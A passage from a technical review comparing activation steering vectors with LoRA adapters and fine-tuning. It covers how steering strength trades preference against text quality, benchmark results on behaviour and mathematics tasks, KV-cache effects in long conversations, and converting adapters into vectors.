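Preference is highest in the last row, even though the model is a fifth as likely to write the praising review as it was at moderate strength. Most of the probability has moved to other text, which may well be nonsense.

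It may also be good text. A model that writes a third review, better than either of the two, gets no credit for it, so this utility is narrower than the everyday word suggests. The utility formula can also fail when the two answers differ in length. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the researchers allow averaging over tokens in that case, but the averaged values are not probabilities of whole answers and can add up to more than 1. If both are 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the formula is undefined.

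### The shape of the curves

The experiments evaluated the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a classification test for psychopathic tendencies, open questions about seeking power, and ten AxBench concepts. The LoRA adapters and weight updates changed the last matrix of one feed-forward block, and the vectors acted on the residual stream at the same depth.

All the methods produced similarly shaped curves. Preference rises almost linearly at low strengths, then bends and levels off. Utility is highest near zero strength and declines in both directions before also levelling off. In a few cases, a very weak intervention improved utility slightly.

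However, the curves don't share a horizontal scale. A strength of 1 applies a trained adapter's update unchanged, but its meaning for a vector depends on the vector's length. The similar shapes therefore show that every method eventually trades utility for preference, but not that they all do so at the same rate.

*Why Steering Works* explains the shapes by how far steering moves the hidden state from where the model normally operates. During training, hidden states occupy only a small part of the space available to them, and the later layers learn to process states from that part. A small push keeps the state within it or close by. A large one produces a state that the later layers have never had to handle, and the text deteriorates. The researchers describe the decline with

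D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered state is most normal, L sets how far the operator can push before the decline sets in, and p sets how steep it is. Each of the three can differ between positive and negative strengths. Preference and utility then follow

preference = (am + c)·D(m) + b

utility = u·D(m) + b′

Preference has a term that grows with m, because the push points towards the concept. Utility has none, so it can only follow the decline. To see what this implies, let m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, a = 1 and u = 4, and set the other constants to zero:

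| Strength m | D(m) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

The first five units of strength raise preference by 4 points and lower utility by 0.8. The next five raise preference by only 1 point and lower utility by another 1.2. Beyond that, both fall. If real models behave like this, most of the benefit comes at low strength, and an operator who pushes for the last bit of the behaviour loses much more utility for each point gained.

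The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 would be a perfect fit). This is limited support for the explanation, because the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, counting both directions, and a curve that flexible will fit most smooth bends. The researchers also used the curves to infer the departure from normal states, rather than measuring it directly. On held-out data, R² fell to 0.70 for one LoRA adapter on Qwen.

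### Adapters and vectors at about the same effect

One could test which method is more precise by setting an adapter and a vector to the same preference and comparing their utility. The closest data in the paper's tables are judge scores for the ten AxBench concepts, where "overall" is again the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores.

| Method | Training | Gemma, concept | Gemma, overall | Qwen, concept | Qwen, overall |
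|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Ordinary | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.49 | 1.32 |
| LoRA | RePS | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| LoRA | SPLIT | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| Vector | Difference-in-means | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Vector | Ordinary | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Vector | RePS | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| Vector | SPLIT | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

On Gemma, the RePS adapter and the RePS vector have similar concept scores (1.74 and 1.70), and the adapter has the better overall score (1.65 against 1.56), which would fit the usual account. But on Qwen, the vector scores higher than the adapter under both ordinary training and RePS, by a wider margin. The closest match in the table is between Qwen's SPLIT adapter and its RePS vector, which have the same concept score and almost the same overall score.

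These differences are weak evidence because each score is based on just 80 answers, eight for each of ten concepts. If four answers fell from perfect to zero, the overall score would drop by 0.1, which is more than the adapter's lead on Gemma. The scores also can't be compared with those in AxBench's own table, because the unsteered models already score 0.50 and 0.47 on these requests.

SPLIT is the paper's own training objective. With ℒ₊ and ℒ₋ for the negative log-probabilities of the two answers, it minimises

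λ₊ℒ₊ + λ₋ℒ₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (ℒ₋ − ℒ₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The last term rewards preference for the concept only until the gap between the answers reaches θ, so training stops increasing the gap once the model clearly prefers the concept. With this objective, the adapter and the vector perform about equally well on both models. The vector that needs no gradient training performs far worse. It also scored only 53% and 55% on the psychopathy test, where the unsteered models scored 50% and nearly every intervention trained with the ordinary method, RePS or SPLIT scored at least 96%. On this evidence, how the operator trains the intervention matters more than whether it is a vector or an adapter.

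### Invented facts and repetition in summaries

Judge scores and log-odds give little idea of what the damage to the text looks like. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They applied difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, each made from 100 contrasting samples, at strengths from −5 to 5.

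For sentiment, topic and readability the vectors worked. These are averages for the smallest Llama model on news articles, with prompts for comparison:

| Setting | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 |
| Vector at −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Discouraging prompt | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Vector at 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
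| Vector at 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

In these figures, increasing the strength moves the output in the intended direction, but the size of the change is uneven and differs between behaviours. A strength of −1 lowers sentiment by 0.22 and −2 lowers it by 0.47, about twice as much. A strength of 1 raises sentiment by 0.28 and 2 raises it by 0.87, about three times as much. For topic, the first step up has almost no effect.

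The summaries got much worse above a strength of about 2 in either direction, in two stages. First, the model invented facts that suited the steering. For example, a positive vector can add cheerful events that the article never mentioned. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, presumably because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing what it claims. At higher strengths, the model repeated words associated with the vector. The topic score then fell because the text no longer had a coherent topic.

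The invented facts are the more worrying stage, because the summary still reads well. A fluency score wouldn't catch them.

The toxicity vector, by contrast, reduced text quality at strengths just above 1 but had almost no effect on toxicity until a strength of 2, when the text was already becoming incoherent. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector has to overcome. For sentiment, quality held steady between −1.5 and 1.5. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that made smaller ones incoherent.

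One of the quality measures counts how many words a summary shares with a reference written in advance. Even a good summary should lose some overlap when steering makes its tone more optimistic, so part of the gradual decline may reflect successful steering, but the repetition at high strength is a real loss of quality.

Prompts barely affected text quality. They gave weaker control than vectors on small models and about the same on large ones. Using both gave the best results. On Gemma 12B, a vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to around 0.5 in either direction. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough. The prompt produces much of the shift, so the vector can stay at strengths that do little harm to text quality. The prompt added less as vector strength increased.

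### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, asked whether these losses depend on the kind of model. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to carry out requests, as chat assistants do. They used both versions of four models, three from the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3-3B, and tried to make them write about 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots, golf or the liver, in response to vague requests like "Tell a story".

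They compared prompts and rank-2 LoRA adapters with three activation methods: difference-in-means, inference-time intervention (ITI) and Linear AcT. ITI trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses the direction that separates them as the steering vector. Linear AcT fits a linear function that makes activations from one set resemble those from the other, so its shift depends on the input.

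On base models, the activation methods could introduce the concept, but fluency and instruction-following fell sharply whenever they did so reliably. Difference-in-means had the best balance of the three and takes the least compute. The steered models typically failed by repeating text, and one wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. LoRA and prompts produced text that was more fluent and contained more of the concept.

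On instruction-tuned models, the activation methods hardly worked. The steered text was fluent and answered the request, but it was usually indistinguishable from the unsteered model's output. Larger models were also harder to steer.

This seems to conflict with *Why Steering Works*, where vectors steered two instruction-tuned models well. Steering strength may explain much of the difference. A push that is too weak would leave the text fluent and barely changed, so tuned models may just need a stronger one. How the vector is trained matters too. Difference-in-means was also the weakest vector on the tuned Gemma and Qwen models, and Macocco and colleagues didn't include vectors trained by RePS or a similar objective. Their result does suggest that a strength that works on a base model may not work on the chat version.

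The ranking reversed when the aim was to remove a behaviour. On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, all three activation methods reduced toxicity more than either LoRA or an instruction to be polite. Wu and colleagues had found that prompting kept a concept out of ordinary answers better than vectors did, but worked less well than vectors once the user pushed against the instruction. The provocative prompts resemble the second case. However, the test covered only one behaviour, and the instructions to be polite were simple, so a better prompt might have reduced toxicity more.

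The study also shows that many strength tests have measured quality badly. Researchers often use perplexity, which is low when another language model finds the text predictable, as a stand-in for fluency. Across all the combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. Endless repetition is extremely predictable, so a curve based only on perplexity can make ruined text look like an improvement. A passage that just repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 17.5 for a well-written sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was a much better measure of fluency, with a correlation of 0.81.

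### One strength for every situation

In these tests the researcher can choose a good strength after seeing the whole curve, but developers have to set a deployed system's strength before they know what users will type. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore choose one strength for each vector on held-out data and use it in all later tests. A method then has to pass three gates: it must control the behaviour on ordinary questions, preserve scores on general tests such as MMLU, and keep working when the wording changes.

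The tests are multiple-choice, and the main measure is the average probability that the model gives to the intended option. On the refusal questions, Ding and colleagues report results on all three gates for difference-in-means and ITI on four models, including two from the Llama 2 family. All eight combinations failed the first gate, which requires a method to do well on absolute control, improvement and stability together. Even ITI on Gemma-7B failed it, despite raising accuracy from 32% to 74%. On every model, difference-in-means passed the second gate and ITI failed it. Only difference-in-means on Gemma-7B passed the third.

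That one pass deserves a closer look. The third gate uses the worst case among several changes of wording, and on these questions the worst case was always Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The score for robustness is the share of the original result that remains:

| Model, with difference-in-means | Ordinary wording | Base64 | Share kept | Third gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
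| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Fail |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | Fail |
| Gemma-7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Pass |

Gemma ends up at 0.48, the same as Llama-2-13B, but passes because it started from a lower score. All 16 Base64 results that Ding and colleagues report for refusal and hallucination lie between 0.46 and 0.51, about what a model would get by guessing between two options. Models of this size and age probably couldn't read the encoded questions even without steering. The table includes no unsteered model for comparison, so we can't tell whether steering failed or the models didn't understand the questions.

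Adding a role-playing preamble, one of the milder changes, lowered the hallucination score for Llama-2-7B from 0.78 to 0.67 with difference-in-means and from 0.83 to 0.68 with ITI. For refusal on Llama-2-13B, the same kind of preamble raised the scores, for example from 0.75 to 0.88 with ITI. The effect of a fixed intervention evidently depends a good deal on the text around the question, which can sometimes improve it.

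The way Ding and colleagues choose the strength may also put the vectors at a disadvantage. They pick the value that gives the most control, without considering general ability, and then test general ability at the second gate. An operator who cared about both would probably accept less control to preserve more general ability.

### Long conversations

A steering strength that is safe for one answer may be too high by the tenth. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this to the KV cache in *Prompt-Activation Duality*. When the model generates a steered token, the layers above the point of steering compute keys and values from the shifted hidden state and store them. Every later token attends to these entries and is also steered itself. Kang and colleagues call this cache contamination and identify it as a main reason that steered dialogues lose coherence over successive turns.

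Suppose the operator steers only the tokens the model writes. The user begins with a 400-token message, each reply has 200 tokens, and each later question has 20. At the end of the first reply, a third of the cache comes from steered tokens. After ten replies, more than three-quarters does. Because attention takes a weighted average, the shift it passes on is bounded, but a growing share of what the model attends to is slightly shifted. The steered replies also stay in the conversation as text, so the model continues in their style.

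Bao and colleagues rely on the same persistence when they steer a few prompt tokens and let the cache carry the effect forward. They apply the operator once instead of reapplying it at each step, as steering every token does.

An adapter also changes the cached keys and values, so it could have the same problem. But it trains on whole passages in which it has altered every earlier token, so training can correct for the effect, at least up to the length of the training examples. The same is true of a vector trained by gradient descent on every token. Difference-in-means doesn't correct for the effect, because it computes the vector without running the steered model.

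Kang and colleagues propose deriving the steering signal from the contribution of a system prompt (the operator's standing instruction) to attention, and varying the signal's strength by token.

### The price of retuning

The right strength depends on the vector, the behaviour, the model and the prompt. In the summarisation study, steering needed a strength of 1.5 without a matching prompt and 0.5 with one. An operator who tunes a vector at 1.5 and later adds a matching line to the system prompt may therefore be steering three times as strongly as needed. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single chat exchanges, while operators increasingly run the same models as agents that use tools over many steps.

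Each such change requires another search, which can easily take more computation than making the vector did. Braun and colleagues tried 11 strengths (counting zero) on 250 articles, with news summaries of up to 150 tokens, or up to 412,500 generated tokens for one behaviour on one model. An operator could make do with five strengths and 50 articles, or up to 37,500 tokens, but would have to repeat the search after every change, even though the vector stays the same.

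Grading the outputs adds to the computation, but Macocco and colleagues show how to reduce this. They cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10 by having the judge model give its score before its explanation. A small text-comparison model could also replace the judge for scoring the presence of a concept, since the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.97. Checking a summary for invented facts is harder to automate this way because a person or model has to compare the summary with its source.

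An adapter's training strength might hold up better than a vector's chosen strength when the prompt, wording or conversation length changes, but FaithSteer-BENCH can't show whether it does because it tests only vectors.

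## Task training: accuracy at different numbers of trained parameters

School mathematics problems have one right answer, so researchers can score a model's answers directly. Most studies of behaviour rely on judge models or indirect measures, because there is no answer key for a formal tone or a cheerful summary. With mathematics problems, researchers can fine-tune all of a model's weights, train a much smaller intervention on the same problems, and compare the scores. The difference gives some idea of how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour the smaller intervention reproduces.

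Two models with equal accuracy can still behave differently. If each solves 80% of the problems, they could differ on as many as 40% of them, because each may fail where the other succeeds. A large gap in accuracy is more informative, because it means the smaller intervention didn't learn something that full fine-tuning did.

### Six tasks and three sizes of intervention

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports experiments on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks. The tasks are answering true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ), filling a blank with one of two options (Winogrande), answering school science questions (ARC-Challenge), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), solving multiple-choice algebra problems (AQuA) and evaluating nested lists of operations (ListOps). Adila and colleagues averaged results over five training runs for each small intervention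 but ran full fine-tuning only once.

Their paper uses "steering" for two quite different things, which makes the results easy to misread. These are the interventions that matter here:

- LoRA at rank 8 trains 0.26–0.45% of the parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B it is the same size as the 42 MB adapter in the cost calculations.
- The activation adapter, also at rank 8, computes a shift from the hidden state at the end of every layer. It trains about 0.04% of the parameters, or 0.02% on the largest model.
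- The single-vector variant adds one trained constant at the end of every layer and trains 0.001–0.003%. It is the only true steering vector of the three.

The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points. It also includes a rank-1 activation adapter, which stores only twice as many numbers as the vectors.

| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | Activation adapter, rank 8 | Activation adapter, rank 1 | One vector per layer |
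|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The +0.5 covers the five tasks other than ARC-Challenge, and LoRA averages +0.2 on the same five. The vectors' −1.7 on Llama-3.1-8B should probably be −1.4, because the paper lists a ListOps score of 66.4 against 67.2 as a loss of 2.8 points instead of 0.8.

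Averaged over the models, the vectors score 3.1 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA about 0.8 below. This fits the usual account of the trade-off, though the vectors' loss is small given that they have less than a hundredth of LoRA's parameters. Much of the loss seems to come from the vectors adding the same shift for every input. The rank-1 adapter has nearly as few parameters, but its shift varies with the input, and it scores 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than the vectors on three of the four models.

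The results don't support the abstract's claim that the activation adapter consistently outperforms LoRA. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA scores higher on all six tasks. On Gemma, the adapter's lead comes entirely from ListOps, where LoRA averaged 53.6% with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. Over the other five tasks, LoRA averages +0.4 and the adapter −0.7. Even the constant vectors reached 61.9% on ListOps, so LoRA's poor score there seems to come from unstable training rather than a lack of capacity.

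The comparison has two other weaknesses. Gemma scored only 51.4% on Winogrande after full fine-tuning, and guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the vectors' exact match with that score is very weak evidence that they work as well as fine-tuning. The main results also omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so a three-point gap could be a small part of the gain from fine-tuning or most of it.

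### Open-ended instructions

Adila and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions with example answers, then compared its answers on 805 new instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate corrects for answer length.

| Method | Parameters trained | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.49% | 0.51 |
| Activation adapter, non-linear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.34% | 0.48 |
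| Activation adapter, linear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.00% | 0.53 |
| ReFT, rank 16, every layer | 0.05% | 10.96% | 0.43 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26% | 10.52% | 0.48 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.52% | 9.59% | 0.40 |
| ReFT, rank 4, four layers | 0.004% | 9.50% | 0.49 |

The best activation adapter leads the rank-8 LoRA by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about half a point. Its lead over the rank-16 LoRA is clearer, but the rank-16 LoRA scored below the rank-8 one, and LoRA shouldn't get worse with more parameters. The researchers tried only two learning rates for LoRA, so more tuning might have fixed this. The test doesn't include constant vectors.

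### Combining both kinds of update

The researchers tested the prediction that weight updates and activation adapters complement each other by combining a rank-8 LoRA with a rank-64 activation adapter on three models and three tasks. Forcing the output directions of the LoRA and the adapter to be orthogonal raised the score in seven of the nine model-task pairs.

The paper reports that joint training beats either method alone by up to 3.8 points. That figure appears to come from BoolQ on the smaller Llama model, where the combination scored 88.5% and the rank-8 LoRA 84.7%. A rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%. Across all nine cases, the rank-16 LoRA averages 61.8% and the orthogonal combination 61.4%. Without one case that had very noisy runs, the combination is slightly ahead, so the two seem to perform about the same. These results give no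 good evidence that combining the two kinds of update beats using a larger adapter, though there may be other reasons to combine them.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The training described so far used example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* uses this method to train one vector at the end of each layer. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) report that these vectors add about 0.0016% to the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model.

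They compared the vectors with full training and with a rank-4 LoRA on the last matrix of every feed-forward block. These are the accuracies when training and testing used the same collection of problems, either GSM8K or MATH, a harder collection:

| Problems and model | Untrained | Full training | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
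| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

In every row, the vectors recover at least 80% of the gain from full training. Across all 16 comparisons, including those where the researchers trained on one collection and tested on the other, the vectors average 1.5 points below full training and LoRA averages 0.7 points above it.

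The vectors fell short of full training in ten of the 16 comparisons. LoRA closed the gap completely in two of those, narrowed it in seven, and did slightly worse than the vectors in one, so the paper's claim that LoRA always closes the gap is a little too strong. LoRA is still usually more accurate than the vectors. This may be because its shift can vary by token, or because it has more parameters (about 18 times as many on an 8-billion-parameter model), and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

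Full training doesn't always give the highest accuracy either. On MATH with the smallest general model, both methods that train few parameters beat it by at least 6.9 points. The researchers suggest that training fewer parameters prevents overfitting, but they also say that they explored only a narrow range of training settings, so full training may have needed better ones. The training method affects accuracy more than the number of trained parameters does in any of these comparisons. In Adila and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.0% on GSM8K after full fine-tuning on example answers, compared with 70.4% here when only vectors were trained.

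Adila and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. Its GSM8K score rose from 10.2% to 81.5% with LoRA and 84.7% with their non-linear activation adapter, with reported spreads of 0.7 and 0.5 points over three runs. The starting score is oddly low for a reasoning model. Answers were limited to 1,025 tokens, so training may mostly have taught the model to finish within the limit. *Tina* (2025) applies LoRA to the same model, partly because an operator can turn the reasoning behaviour on or off by switching the adapter.

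### Whether vectors amplify abilities the model already has

According to the amplification hypothesis, reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that the model can already do and doesn't teach it anything new. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* presents the vectors' success as direct evidence for this. But the argument assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features, which is already most of the conclusion. The experiments with triggered risk-taking showed that a constant vector can have quite complicated effects once later layers process it.

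Some of the improvement must also come from learning the expected format. The program gave credit only for a correct answer inside a special box, so an untrained model got nothing for a problem it solved but didn't box. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 1.1% therefore doesn't mean that it could solve only 1% of school mathematics problems. Learning the format supports the hypothesis in one sense, since boxing an answer is hardly a new reasoning ability, but it also makes the gains less impressive.

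Better evidence comes from a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested a larger Qwen model and the same instruction-tuned Llama model on six collections of mathematics problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling each token | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
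| Vectors at every layer, sampling | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full training, sampling | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Vectors again recover nearly all of the gain. But always taking the most probable token, without any training, gives two-thirds of the improvement for Llama and about a third for Qwen. Part of the effect of training is therefore to make the model less random, which doesn't require it to learn any new mathematics.

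The researchers then trained a vector at one layer at a time. On Qwen, the best single layer reached 40.1% accuracy. A vector at the last layer raised accuracy to 29.4%, achieving about half of the gain from full training, mostly by making the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the start of the untrained model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. For Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

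A two-letter word contains no mathematics, so the amplification hypothesis looks right for this part of the gain. A single token also reproduces most of this vector's effect, which weakens the case for using the vector instead of a prompt. With Llama, the word even outperformed the last-layer vector when the model always took the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps, because it pushes in the same direction at every position, including where no opening word is needed.

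The explanation is less complete for middle layers, where vectors work best. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors at different layers don't just pass the same direction along. They also tested all-layer vectors on related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain from its own vectors, but vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base version only 28%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned version worse. Related models evidently share some of what the vectors act on, but an operator can't count on a vector trained on one model working on another.

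This evidence makes amplification a good explanation for these particular gains, but it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning ever teaching a new ability. If the full training in these experiments taught the models little that was new, we can't infer what a much longer training run could do from the fact that vectors can match it.

### How little capacity reinforcement learning needs

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues published in September 2025, offers a more general reason why small interventions do so well. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the model gets one score per attempt, so each attempt provides roughly one bit of information about what the operator wants. In one of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, for a total of

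10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 LoRA on every matrix has nearly ten times as many parameters as that. Its accuracy matched that of full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, within the noise in training. The one-bit estimate is an upper limit for this kind of training, but other algorithms might extract more from each attempt.

LoRA can go much smaller. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce TinyLoRA, which freezes almost all of the adapter. As *How Low Can You Go* (2026) explains, it gives each weight matrix some fixed factors and places a small matrix R between them, where

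R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and every weight matrix in the model shares them. With u = 13, a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K, and the 13 trained numbers take up 26 bytes. On harder problems, Morris and colleagues recovered 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

Twenty-six bytes seem too few to hold a method for doing arithmetic, so this result is probably the best evidence yet for amplification. However, the choice of model also contributed to the result. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its GSM8K and MATH tests because Qwen2.5's pretraining data had already improved that model's mathematics.

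TinyLoRA also shows that a method that changes weights can train far fewer parameters than the thousands in a steering vector for one layer. Its shift still varies with the input, as with any change to a weight matrix. An operator would have to keep the frozen factors in memory, but could use the same ones for every behaviour.

Supervised training on example answers provides information about every token, rather than the single score per attempt that reinforcement learning provides. Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. In Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiments, high-rank LoRA learned about as well as full fine-tuning, while low-rank adapters learned more slowly once they ran out of capacity. Operators usually teach a tone or persona with example answers, so 13 parameters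 may not be enough for that.

Most behaviour adapters probably have far more capacity than their training data can fill. As a rough limit, Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising text takes about one bit per token and that a network can store about two bits per parameter. On that estimate, 72 example answers of 200 tokens each contain at most 14,400 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B could hold over five million. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) similarly finds that trained LoRA adapters, especially high-rank ones, concentrate their effect in far fewer directions than their rank allows.

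How much an adapter learns also depends on where it is placed. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even when both had the same number of trained parameters. This is another reason to think that AxBench, which adapted only an attention matrix, underrated LoRA.

### Few parameters don't mean little computation

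Training fewer parameters saves a lot of memory but much less arithmetic. For a square weight matrix with N rows and a rank-R adapter, Thinking Machines Lab counts 3N² multiplications per token for full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6NR for LoRA. With N = 4,096 and R = 8, LoRA trains 0.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but does 67% as much arithmetic for that matrix. LoRA still has to run the backward pass through the frozen weights, and so does training a vector at every layer.

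In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate all the attempts. The runs in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* used up to 128 attempts per problem and took between 2.5 and 120 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, depending on the model, so the longest used 1,920 GPU-hours. The vectors drastically reduce storage but not compute, although the paper claims a drastic reduction in both. They are as small as difference-in-means vectors but can take many thousands of times as long to prepare.

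### What accuracy leaves out

A program that checks only the final answer gives a correct response the same score even if it is rude, switches languages or is three times as long as before. Reinforcement learning doesn't discourage such changes unless the reward accounts for them. A vector that raises the probability of "To" at the start of an answer also raises it when the user asks for a poem.

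These tests also don't measure graded control or combination. The goal was to get as many answers right as possible, so there was no reason to try half strength. Working step by step helps with nearly every mathematics problem, so a constant shift suits the task. Success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that vectors can produce a persona or selective refusal, which need different shifts for different requests. There is some evidence for adapters outside mathematics. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* describes a study in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when LLaMA-7B learned from human preferences.

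Side effects are the biggest omission. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly report accuracy and parameter counts and haven't studied broader side effects. Research on forgetting gives some idea of the side effects of adapters. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than supervised training did.

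But LoRA also makes models forget, and Sawada and Goyal report that learning more with it generally means retaining less. On three models, adding a penalty that spreads the adapter's effect over more directions reduced the damage to predictions of Wikipedia text, on average, at every rank they tested from 16 upwards. These findings compare adapters with full fine-tuning or with other adapters, so they do not show whether a vector that loses three points of accuracy also does less damage to the model's other abilities.

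## Conversion and combination: turning adapters into vectors and adding several behaviours

A thousand steering vectors take up less memory than one rank-8 adapter, but an adapter can learn a shift that varies with the input. Kunda and colleagues try to get some of both advantages by training an adapter for each behaviour, extracting a vector from it and serving only the vector.

### From an adapter to a vector

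Their method, First-Order Steering, has four steps:

1. Train a separate LoRA adapter for each behaviour.
2. Multiply the adapter's update by a strength s. For many prompts, compute the derivative of the hidden state with respect to s at s = 0, which is how fast the hidden state starts to move as the adapter is turned up from zero.
3. Average these derivatives over the prompts.
4. Put the adapter aside and use the average as a steering vector.

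With several behaviours, the steered state is h' = h + s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, where each a is the average derivative for one adapter.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and the adapter shifts it by 0.6s − 0.2s² on one prompt and by s + 0.1s² on another. The derivatives at s = 0 are 0.6 and 1, so the vector is their average, 0.8.

| At s = 1 | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter's actual shift | 0.4 | 1.1 |
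| Shift predicted by that prompt's derivative | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Vector's shift | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The vector's error is 0.4 on the first prompt and 0.3 on the second. Of this, 0.2 and 0.1 arise because the derivative gives a straight-line approximation to a curved shift. The other 0.2 on each prompt comes from averaging two different derivatives. It reflects the variation around the average shift, which no constant vector can reproduce.

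Halving the strength cuts the errors from curvature to a quarter but only halves the errors from averaging. The vector's shift also halves, so the averaging errors stay just as large relative to it. This is because the vector applies the same shift to every prompt, even at a weak setting.

A simpler way to convert an adapter is to run the prompts with the adapter on and off and average the difference in hidden states. In the example this gives 0.75, the best possible constant at full strength. Kunda and colleagues don't include this method in their comparison, so their results can't show whether taking derivatives is worth the extra effort.

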